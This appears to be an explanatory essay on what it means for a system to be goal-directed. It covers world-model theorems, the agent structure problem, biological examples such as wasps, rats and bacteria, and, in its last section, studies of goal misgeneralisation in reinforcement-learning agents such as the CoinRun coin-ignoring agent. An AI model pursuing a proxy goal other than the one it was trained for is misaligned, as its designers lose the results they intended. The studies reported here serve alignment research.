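*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions: that the agent never chooses at random and that it can always observe the state of its environment.

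A robot's bets are less informative if it can choose between them at random. Exactly one of the two bets comes true, so a robot that tosses a coin wins half the time without knowing anything about its motor, which is at least half as good as the best policy. Cifuentes therefore requires *δ* to be below 0.5, and looks for the point where the robot becomes more likely to choose one bet than the other. The guarantee is also weaker. With 100 tries, a true probability of 0.7 and a *δ* of 0.2, the maximum error rises from about 0.05 to 0.08.

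The result for agents that can't see is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same. A blind robot in the corridor can press buttons at random after its first press. With no deadline, it will eventually press "right" in the middle cell ten times, and each of those presses has a 70% chance of moving it. So the robot can win its bets as often as a robot that sees perfectly. It only needs to know the motor's reliability when it chooses between the bets.

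Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on how the goals are written. The goals refer to the real states of the environment, so a blind robot can achieve one without realising it. If goals referred only to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know anything about its motor. The result might also fail if slow success counted for less, so it may not carry over to tasks with deadlines, like reaching the food in six moves.

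Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals with two alternatives, such as failing once or succeeding several times in a row. By contrast, "at most 7 successes in ten tries", written out formally, is a list of 968 acceptable orders of success and failure. An optimal robot with a 70% chance of moving on each try would choose to bet on three successes in a row (34%) over one failure (30%), but on one failure over four successes in a row (24%). From these two choices, an experimenter can work out that the probability of moving is between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't choose at random, the maximum error with these goals shrinks roughly in proportion to log *n* / *n*.

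### The good regulator theorem

An older and better-known theorem seems to prove something similar with far fewer conditions. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps something else steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

*General agents contain world models* argues that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves much less than the title of their paper suggests. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always responds to the same situation in the same way. Varying the response could only make the outcome more varied. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the environment.

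But the policy may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a wine cellar stays at 12° in any weather as long as its door is shut. Someone who always keeps it shut is a perfect regulator with a deterministic policy, but needn't know anything about the weather, and nobody could learn about the weather by watching the door. If the cellar needed heating on cold days and cooling on hot ones, the regulator's actions would have to carry some information about the weather. They still wouldn't have to contain a prediction of how the weather will change, which is what the newer theorem recovers for its environments.

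The good regulator theorem also has little to do with goals, because its standard for a regulator is how predictable the outcome is. A cellar that is always at 40° is as predictable as one that is always at 12°, but only the second is suitable for storing wine.

### The agent structure problem

The world-model theorem shows that an agent's policy must contain certain information, but not how the agent is organised. Richens and his co-authors say their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Because the procedure uses only the agent's choices, a huge table listing the right first press for every bet would also count as containing a model.

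*Agent structure problem*, by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, is about whether a system's behaviour can reveal how it is organised. Dovetail conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later described his own version and offered a bounty for progress on it.

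Alex Altair set out Dovetail's version in 2024 in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. His working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three parts. A world model starts out uninformed and is updated from observations. A planning module generates possible actions and uses the world model to predict their results. A representation of the agent's values determines which result is preferred. Altair imagines running a large collection of policies in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform badly, then asks whether the remaining policies have these three parts.

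Lookup tables are the obvious counterexample. For any policy that performs well, a table could list the same action for every sequence of observations, as with Shah's noughts-and-crosses player. The table would survive along with the policy it copies, even though it has no planning module and no values.

As a remedy, Altair proposes limiting the length of a policy's description. If a system makes one of two observations at each step, a table needs over a billion rows to cover every possible sequence of 30 observations. A much shorter policy with the same behaviour has to exploit some pattern, and Altair hopes the best way to do so is with an agent-like structure. Very short programs can't do much, so Altair sets the limit high enough to allow at least one policy with the full structure.

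He also considers adding environments that a given table has no rows for. This remedy fits the task account well, since it relies only on behaviour. But someone could always write a longer table that covers the new environments, so it excludes particular tables rather than tables in general.

A limit on length still allows short rules that happen to work. In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall eventually gets out. That rule takes a few words and solves every such maze without a map, a plan or any representation of the exit. Altair concludes that the environments must be varied enough that simple rules fail. Nobody knows how much variety that requires. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves open whether a collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments.

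In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Larissa Albantakis compares two kinds of artificial creature, controlled by small networks that differ in structure but evolved in the same simple simulated environment. In one kind of network, signals travel in only one direction, while in the other, some of the parts affect each other. The two kinds performed equally well, but Albantakis argues that only the second forms a whole with some causal independence from its surroundings. She concludes that to judge whether goals mean anything to a system, we have to look at what it is rather than what it does. Since both kinds evolved in one simple environment, harder and more varied tasks might still favour one structure.

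Comments under Wentworth's post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* suggest other possible counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably changes distant objects, but it mostly leaves them disordered, and the set of disordered arrangements may be too large to count as a target. A virus can make a whole population cough without planning anything, though one might reply that something with goals could have designed the virus.

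Altair hopes for a result that gives the least agent structure a machine-learning model could have, given its size, running time and performance. But he hasn't yet defined how to measure agent structure, so he doesn't claim to have even a precise conjecture. He lists some easier results that might be worth proving, including that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. The world-model theorem is a version of this, if a table can count as containing a model.

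Dovetail argues that if the conjecture is false, some systems can perform well in many environments without being agents, and that these systems would be less dangerous. That doesn't follow if the danger comes from what a system brings about. A table that copies a harmful agent's behaviour in every environment would do the same harm. A system without agent structure would be safer only if it behaved differently somewhere, for example by failing in circumstances its designers hadn't covered.

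### A world model isn't a stored goal

Proving that every general agent must contain a world model would not prove that it must also contain a goal. The robot's knowledge that its motor works 70% of the time is equally useful for reaching food and for avoiding it. Richens and his co-authors describe three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own procedure finds a world model from a policy and a goal. The experimenter supplies the goal in every bet, so the procedure can't reveal what the robot would pursue if nobody gave it one.

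A system that takes instructions may still have to store some information about its goal. Suppose a lamp in the middle of the corridor flashes "left" or "right" and then goes out, and the robot has to finish at that end. Once the lamp is off, the robot sees the same thing in both cases but has to move in different directions, so something else must differ, such as its memory or the direction it is facing. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, call the amount of information an agent must maintain about its goal *relevant goal information*. The robot here needs one bit, and a robot with eight equally likely destinations might need up to three.

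This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that has only ever had one task. A robot that always goes towards food needs no memory of which task it is doing, because its task never changes. Its goal might be stored in a separate part, or it might be a consequence of how its sensors connect to its motors.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system. They are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. A thermostat illustrates the general idea. If you turn the dial from 18° to 22°, the thermostat keeps the room at 22° as reliably as it kept it at 18°. The dial setting therefore stores the target temperature. A ball in a bowl has no equivalent part, so it isn't retargetable in Flint's sense.

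A system can store a goal without stabilising it. A thermostat stores a target temperature, but if somebody turns the dial, it doesn't restore the old target. A person who writes down a destination and checks the note after a distraction both stores the goal and stabilises it. An investigator could test whether a system stabilises its goal by altering the stored goal and seeing whether the system restores it.

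Such tests first need a way to find the right part. *Defining agents*, another Dovetail page, suggests that detecting an agent would probably involve finding where it represents its world model and its values. Researchers often search a network by training a second program to read some quantity from the network's internal activity, and they have decoded rough goal locations from a language model this way. But *General agents contain world models* warns that when the second program is trained on the right answers, it can be unclear whether the information was in the network, the program or both.

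Changing the suspected part and watching the behaviour gives better evidence, though the results can still be ambiguous. If an investigator alters part of a robot and it stops reaching its food, the change may have damaged its goal, its map or its ability to plan. Arghal and colleagues note that these failures can look very similar from outside. If the robot starts heading just as reliably for something else, a change of goal is more likely, but it would do the same if it now mistook the other object for food.

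## Do living things fit the definition?

Biologists and philosophers defined goals by how a system copes with changing circumstances long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, quotes the biologist E. S. Russell, who wrote in 1945 that goal-directed activity persists towards its goal, uses alternative means to the same end and gets results despite difficulties. Other scientists and philosophers of the period developed what Ernest Nagel called *system-property* theories. They hoped to define goal-directedness by patterns of behaviour, without mentioning intentions, so that one definition would cover a hunting falcon, a working kidney and a heat-seeking missile.

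### Feedback

An early version of the definition came out of the Second World War. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and a target.

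Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the system stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement isn't directed to any final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next.

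A snake striking at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in this sense. The strike is so fast that the snake probably can't use anything it sees after the movement has started. In terms of tasks, the snake can catch frogs that sit in different places before the strike, but not frogs that jump after the strike begins. An experimenter who used only stationary frogs couldn't distinguish this snake from an animal that corrects its aim during the strike.

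Feedback doesn't guarantee success. Suppose two machines each start out pointing 10 degrees away from a light and repeatedly correct their direction. The first corrects by half its current error each time, so the error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. The second corrects by two and a half times its error, so it swings to 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 on the original side, then 33.75 on the other. Both machines respond to the light, but only the first completes the task of pointing at it.

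Rosenblueth and his co-authors compare the second machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient wants to drink but scores zero on this test. The score would rise if the test included cases where somebody steadies the patient's hand.

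### Matching the response to the circumstances

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined goal-directedness through what he called *directive correlation*, a relation between a response, a circumstance and an outcome. An earlier event influences both the response and the circumstance. If that event had gone differently, both would have changed, and the new pair would still have led to the outcome. The response from one case combined with the circumstance from the other would not have led to it.

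A goalkeeper facing a penalty is a simple example. The kicker's last stride determines where the ball goes, and a keeper who can read the stride dives in that direction.

| | Ball to the left | Ball to the centre | Ball to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dive left | saved | not saved | not saved |
| Stay | not saved | saved | not saved |
| Dive right | not saved | not saved | saved |

This table is a small Cartesian frame, and the task is the set of cells marked "saved". If the three kicks are equally likely, a random dive completes the task a third of the time. The keeper who reads the stride always completes it, so the graded score *G* is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Sommerhoff's requirement that mismatched pairs fail has the same effect as the chance baseline. If every dive saved the ball, there would be no directive correlation, and *G* would be zero.

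The task account doesn't include a common earlier event. Adding one is hardly necessary, because a goalkeeper can't match every kick without some information about where the ball is going.

R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) is closer still to the task account. Braithwaite used the word "variancy" for the set of circumstances in which a behaviour would reach its goal, and called the behaviour *plastic* if this set had more than one member. For a given task, the variancy is the set of environments in which the policy completes it. Tugby also counts a system as plastic if it reaches the outcome by different causal routes. Spare routes raise *G* only if some environment blocks the usual one.

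Nagel added *persistence*, which means that the system compensates for disturbances within some range. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system hadn't compensated. Testing for persistence therefore means comparing the system with one that doesn't respond to the disturbance, which is similar to using the best fixed sequence of moves as the baseline.

Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. The task is to stay near that figure all day, and the environments differ in how much the person drinks and sweats. Healthy kidneys excrete more water after the person drinks several glasses and less after a long run. Kidneys with a fixed output would fail on most days, so healthy kidneys get a high score.

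Under the task account, homeostasis, the upkeep of steady conditions inside the body, is therefore goal-directed. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr agreed, and Mayr gave the regulation of body temperature as an example. But neither wanted to include everything that settles into a stable state. To exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, Nagel borrowed a further condition from Sommerhoff. Roughly, the response and the disturbance must be able to vary independently. A goalkeeper can dive left whichever way the ball goes, whereas the marble's position fixes the force on it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) calls this condition somewhat obscure. The task account excludes the marble for the similar reason that it has no options.

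### When the mouse never comes

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to Braithwaite's theory with the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse ever emerges. Braithwaite inferred a goal from past success in similar circumstances, and here there is no success to observe. If the theory stops requiring success, nothing in the crouching shows that the cat is after a mouse rather than a bird. Okasha gives another example, a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up.

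The obvious reply is that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. The task account already includes this reply, since it covers what a policy would do in environments other than the actual one. Tugby argues that the reply faces the same problems as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen under certain conditions.

In one of Tugby's examples, a cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, its owner would offer it salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat therefore wouldn't have caught one. A graded score allows for occasional interruptions. If owners did this in one house out of a hundred, the cat would still do well across all of them. Tugby mentions a similar proposal about dispositions by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, on which a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of cases.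 He considers it one of the more promising ideas but notes that critics have found problems with it. As with environment classes, somebody has to decide which cases to count and what proportion is suitable.

Andrew Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacles are present. Nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the condition is empty, because even a lazy cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. The equivalent mistake in the task account is to include only environments where the system succeeds in the environment class. As with rigged tasks, the remedy is to choose the class before looking at the results.

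Scheffler also pointed out that the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. It therefore scores well for both getting cream and catching mice, and neither score shows what the crouching was for. An investigator could learn more by changing what happened beforehand. If the cat leaves when the smell and sound of mice disappear, but stays in a house where there has never been any cream, the crouching depends on mice.

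The hardest case for the task account is Douglas Ehring's bird of prey, which tries to kill but systematically misses and only wounds. If odd shadows in its habitat spoil its aim, as in one version that Tugby suggests, testing the bird elsewhere would reveal what it is trying to do. But if it aims badly everywhere, it scores highest on wounding even though it is trying to kill. Its behaviour after a hit provides some evidence of its goal, because a bird that wanted only to wound would have no reason to attack again.

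Barandiaran and Rama make this kind of evidence part of their definition in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They require an animal to start its behaviour in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way and end it appropriately. The animal moves on to something else after succeeding, and after failing it typically tries again, tries another method or gives up in a way that makes sense given its other goals. They reject the simpler idea that a goal is any state in which a system settles, because an animal could then never fail and every living thing's main goal would be to die. The task account avoids that conclusion too, because dying is what Goodwin called an inevitable task.

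Tugby suggests a different response to these examples, that goal-directedness may be a real power of the system, which explains what the cat would do and doesn't just summarise it. He doesn't claim to have proved that goal-directedness can't be defined by what would happen. Either view could be true of a cat that behaves the same way in every environment, and so gets the same scores.

### Bacteria following a chemical

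The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by a simple method. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It also compares the current concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in good directions.

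In a simplified version, a bacterium moves along a line, one unit per step. It turns round with a probability of 10% after a step towards the food and 30% after a step away from it. Its runs therefore last 10 steps on average towards the food and 3.3 steps away from it. It spends three quarters of its time moving towards the food, so in 100 steps it gets about 50 units closer. A bacterium that is equally likely to turn round after either kind of step makes no progress on average.

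If an experimenter moves the food to the other end of the line, the same rule takes the bacterium there. Its *G* for the task "be closer to the food after 100 steps" is about 0.5, because it nearly always succeeds, while random swimming succeeds about half the time. This agrees with Mayr, who described reaching an area with more oxygen as the goal of a bacterium's movement.

But in the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some sugars that it can't use. If the environments include those sugars, the bacterium scores better for "reach the attractive chemical" than for "reach food", much as the mouse in Rajcic and Søgaard's example might do better at finding yellow things than at finding cheese.

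Living things also differ in how well they reach moving targets. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast an amoeba, which follows a source without predicting its path, with a cat, which runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Both can reach a stationary target, but the cat should do better when the target moves quickly, even after allowing for the cat's greater speed.

### Normal anatomy from an abnormal start

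Embryos can reach a normal form even if something goes badly wrong early on. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea-urchin embryos. Single cells could grow into complete but smaller larvae, rather than the half-larvae he would have got if each cell had formed only its usual half of the body. The embryo completes the task "become a complete larva" even with half of its starting material missing.

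Embryos can't recover from every such injury. An experimenter can divide an eight-cell sea-urchin embryo into two groups of four cells by cutting it from top to bottom or across the middle. Both halves can form complete larvae after a vertical cut, but after a horizontal cut the upper half usually becomes a hollow ball of cells that never develops a gut. Both cuts leave four cells, so the score depends on which cuts the experimenter includes as well as on how much each cut removes. The chance baseline is close to zero for both cuts, since cells developing at random would almost never form a larva.

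Frogs can correct defects later in development. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin reported on tadpoles that had developed with misshapen and misplaced jaws and gill arches. Over the next few months these structures moved towards their normal positions and shapes, sometimes along paths that they don't follow in healthy tadpoles. Braithwaite and Nagel had in mind this kind of ability to reach the same result by a different path.

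Okasha doubts that such cases have much in common with animal behaviour. Knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog doesn't help explain how a salamander regrows a leg or how a salmon finds its stream. He gives two other reasons to doubt that goal-directedness is a *natural kind*, a category that exists whether or not people recognise it. Biologists outside psychology and neuroscience rarely use the term, although they use "function" all the time. And psychologists have found that people tend to see purposes where there are none, so scientists may group these processes together only because they all look planned.

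He concludes that if goal-directed processes form a natural kind, they must share an internal feature, and that the best candidate is a representation of the goal that helps cause the process. Behaviour alone seems to him too varied to unite them. People often abandon a goal after one attempt, so human action isn't especially persistent, yet nearly everyone counts it as goal-directed.

A score for a particular task doesn't depend on whether Okasha is right about natural kinds. A salmon and a tadpole can both complete their tasks reliably for unrelated reasons, and both scores can be correct. But his argument is a good reason not to expect much from comparing the two scores. A biologist who learns that both animals have a *G* of 0.9 can predict that each will probably reach its usual result again, but can predict very little else from the scores.

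### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the usual example of an insect that looks clever but isn't. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was in the burrow. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. He did this about 40 times to one wasp, and she repeated the inspection every time. Later writers, including Dennett, presented the story as evidence that insects behave like simple machines.

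In the task account, the result depends on how long Fabre keeps moving the cricket. If he moves it once, the wasp gets it into the burrow on her second attempt, and if he moves it 39 times, she succeeds on her fortieth. She fails only if he never stops, or if the task has a deadline she misses. A wasp that skipped the second inspection would save a lot of time, but she would do better at getting the cricket underground only where somebody keeps interfering. Repeated inspection may even be useful if a moved cricket is a sign that another animal has been near the burrow.

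Barandiaran and Rama would be stricter about the wasp if her repetition is blind. They allow an animal to repeat an action for the sake of its goal, but rule out repetition that just loops. The 40 inspections alone don't show which kind this was, because that depends on whether the wasp would ever have changed her method.

Some wasps do. Fabre himself reported that another group, after two or three interruptions, took hold of the cricket and pulled it straight in. In 2013, the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of the story and found that the experiments had always given mixed results and that endless repetition wasn't the norm. So the story is weak evidence even for the claim that *Sphex* is rigid.

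The hunting spider *Portia* is a better example of how a simple rule can produce impressive results. It takes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even though it loses sight of the prey on the way. It seems to scan the ground before setting off, as if planning a route, but Okasha describes experiments showing that it chooses its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines. A definition that requires planning would exclude *Portia*. Under the task account, its success in reaching prey counts fully, at least when no experimenter has put misleading lines in its way.

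### Habits and goals in rats

Animal psychologists use "goal-directed" more narrowly than Mayr and Nagel did. They often contrast goal-directed behaviour with instinctive behaviour, such as an insect flying towards a light. In *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, Solway and Botvinick define a goal-directed decision as one based directly on predictions of what an action will lead to and how much the animal values that result.

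The main alternative is habit. According to *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science), a habit connects a situation to an action, and the connection gets stronger each time the action brings a reward. A habit therefore depends on what was rewarding in the past, not on what the animal now wants or what the action now achieves.

These differences lead to two kinds of experiment. In *outcome devaluation*, a rat learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill of one food, or pairs that food with something that makes the rat ill. A rat acting on a goal soon does less of the action that produced that food, whereas a rat acting out of habit carries on. Experimenters usually give no food during the test, so the rat can't learn its new preference from the results of its actions.

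In *contingency degradation*, the experimenter breaks the link between action and outcome by giving the rat the food whether or not it presses the lever. Solway and Botvinick report that rats then press the lever less often, even though the food is as good as before.

They also describe an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues in which rats had two levers. Pressing right then left gave one kind of sugar, pressing left then right gave another, and pressing the same lever twice gave nothing. After eating their fill of one sugar, the rats tended to perform the sequence for the other. Both sequences use each lever once, so the rats couldn't have done this just by avoiding a lever.

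A small example relates these experiments to the task account. Suppose a rat has had enough of one of two foods, and its task is to get the other with a single action. The experimenter varies which food the rat has had enough of and whether the lever and chain have swapped foods, and the rat has had time to learn about any swap. The four combinations are environments with equal weight.

| Rat's policy | Original links (of 2) | Swapped links (of 2) |
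|---|---|---|
| Always press the lever | 1 | 1 |
| Go for the food it wants, using the original links | 2 | 0 |
| Go for the food it wants, using the current links | 2 | 2 |
| Chance | 1 | 1 |

Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist whose work Okasha discusses, counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both the current value of the outcome and the causal link between action and outcome. Only the third policy meets both conditions. Over all four environments, the first two policies both have a *G* of zero, although one is a plain habit and the other takes account of what the rat wants. Reporting the two columns separately shows this difference. Okasha thinks Dickinson's second condition is too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn a new causal link.

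The experiments that animal psychologists find informative are also informative under the task account, but the definitions differ in two ways. First, Dickinson requires the rat to represent the causal link and the value of the food, while a rat whose brain somehow contained a table of the right action for every case would also qualify under the task account. Second, if nobody changes the food or the links, a rat that presses the lever out of habit gets its food every time, so its habit rates as highly as deliberate choice under the task account.

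That rating isn't absurd. The lecture notes on habit argue that a habitual action is still directed at an outcome, since the habit exists only because that outcome followed the action in the past. A habit can also change if the rewards change for long enough. The rat's learning is then like further training for a fixed policy, and whether that learning counts depends on the deadline.

Two older maze experiments tested how quickly rats can adapt. In one by Tolman and Honzik, rats had three routes to food. When a barrier closed only the shortest route, they tended to take the second shortest. When the barrier stood on the stretch shared by the two shorter routes, they took the third. In the other, by Blodgett, rats explored a maze for several sessions with no food at the exit. After they found food there, they immediately entered fewer blind alleys. They had been learning the layout in the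 earlier sessions but had no reason to hurry, so an animal that scores low on a task may be able to complete it but not want to.

### Inferring what rats were after

All these experimenters chose the goal themselves and then tested for it. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, an early version of the theory of telic states, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) instead tried to work out rats' goals from their behaviour. A rat sniffed an odour at a central port and then poked its nose into a well on the left or the right to get sugary liquid. One odour meant that the liquid was on the left, another that it was on the right, and a third that the rat could get it from either well. At any given time, one well gave a larger drink or a shorter wait than the other, and the experimenters occasionally changed which well was better without signalling the change.

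Amir and his co-authors considered goals of the form

*g* = *β*₁(large − small) + *β*₂(short − long) + *β*₃(right − left),

where the brackets contain the difference between the number of large and small drinks, short and long waits, and pokes to the right and left. For each rat, they found the weights that made *g* per trial as high as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

Suppose that in 100 trials a rat gets 30 more large drinks than small ones and 40 more short waits than long ones, and uses both wells equally often. The best weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and *g* per trial is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. A rat that chose at random might get 3 more large drinks and 4 more short waits by chance. Its best weights would be the same, but *g* per trial would be only 0.05. The weights therefore show only which outcomes dominate, so *g* per trial is needed to measure how strongly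 they do.

Because even random behaviour has some best-fitting goal, they compared the real rats with simulated ones that smelled the same odours but chose left or right at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights for large drinks and short waits, but not for the right-hand side, and a significantly higher *g* per trial (*p* < 0.0001). When the weights were chosen at random, the real rats did no better than the simulated ones.

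Restricting the goals to three weights largely prevents rigged tasks, and the simulated rats provide a chance baseline. The unsignalled changes also matter, because a rat that always went to the same well would have got the better drink only while that well was the better one. But like MEG, the method can find only goals that somebody thought to include. Because it is based on what the rats obtained, a rat that badly wanted large drinks but was poor at getting them would appear not to want them.

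### Whose goal is it?

An animal's goal can differ from the benefit that explains why its behaviour evolved. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, since they will follow an artificial lamp, but that the behaviour's function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha accepts the distinction but notes that the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. In environments with artificial lamps, plankton score well for staying at a constant light level and less well for avoiding predators, so the task account identifies what Wright calls the goal. It can't identify the function, because a score depends only on what the plankton would do, while function, on the standard theory, depends on past natural selection.

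An animal can even work towards something that harms it. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* is a parasite that has to get from an ant into a sheep. An infected ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws onto the tip, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. If the ant is the system and the fluke is part of its environment, the ant scores well on the task of being at the top of a blade of grass in the evening, but only in environments that contain a fluke. If the fluke is the system instead, it scores well on the task of getting into a sheep.

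Both descriptions are accurate, but only one includes the fluke, the animal that benefits. Okasha's solution is to require "unity of purpose" before describing an evolved organism as if it were an agent with a goal, which means that its traits must all contribute to a single overall end, usually survival and reproduction. The infected ant fails this requirement because it forages for its own good but climbs for the good of the fluke.

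Conflict can also arise among an animal's own genes. Some male fruit flies carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys every sperm that carries a Y chromosome. This greatly reduces the fly's working sperm, but it spreads that X chromosome. The rest of the fly's behaviour, such as courtship, still serves the fly's own reproduction.

The task account has no such requirement, so it can score a divided animal on each task separately. A farmer who wants to protect her sheep can use the prediction that infected ants will be on the grass tips in the evening. A biologist who wants to explain why the ants climb also has to know what the fluke gains, which the ant's score doesn't include.

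## Do trained AI systems fit the definition?

Evolution can give an animal a goal that differs from the benefit its ancestors got from pursuing it, and training can do something similar to an AI system. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison, noting that natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people mostly care about other things, such as food and love. The paper uses the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a trained system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

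### The coin at the end of the level

Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent was rewarded only for collecting it. After 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent was good at reaching the coin. When the experimenters then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

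In the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are the same task, because the same worlds belong to both. More levels of that kind would never have distinguished them. Moving the coin adds worlds that belong to only one of the tasks, and the agent's policy mostly produces worlds that belong to "reach the right-hand end".

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple policy that just kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end. Over so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be luck, but the trained agent also avoids monsters, lava and getting stuck, and Armstrong and colleagues think this plausibly accounts for the gap. In one level, the agent kept jumping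 against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

Whether the trained agent seems to be directed at coins depends on the baseline. It would seem so in comparison with a policy that pressed buttons at random, which would probably collect far fewer coins because it would make little progress through a level. A better baseline for finding out which of two tasks a system is directed at is a policy that completes one task and ignores the other. Langosco and colleagues used such a baseline by working out how often their agent would have run into an invisible coin. The agent missed real coins less often than it would have missed invisible ones, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

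"Reach the right-hand end" can be divided into several tasks, such as "get to the wall" and "keep moving right". Langosco and colleagues separated these two by letting the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and continued through it every time.

The same network contained a second part, the critic, which estimated the reward still to come. Its estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded it was to get to the wall, which isn't what the agent did. So evidence from inside a system can mislead too, at least if it comes from a part that doesn't choose the actions.

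In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, since reaching the line and reaching the yellow object were the same thing during training.

They also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, with a reward for each chest. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was already carrying.

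A system can also fail in new circumstances because it has lost its skills. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau's calculation of how probable it is that a path is an agent's rather than a device's. They constructed paths through a grid to imitate each kind of failure. The probability was 99.99% for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position. It was 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random, as if the system had memorised a single route and then started somewhere else. The task account separates the two failures more simply. A system that has kept its skills scores well on "reach the old position", while one that has lost them scores badly on reaching either the old position or the new one.

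### How often the two tasks have to come apart

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents became much better at getting moved coins if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin loses very little reward in such training. An agent that misses 41% of moved coins, as Armstrong's did, would lose only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and six colleagues, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins anywhere.

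Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained other mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. These mice still relied on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. It calls a level *distinguishing* if a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. Suppose a share *α* of the training levels are distinguishing, rewards run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within *ε* of the best possible. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can produce a policy that pursues only the wrong goal.

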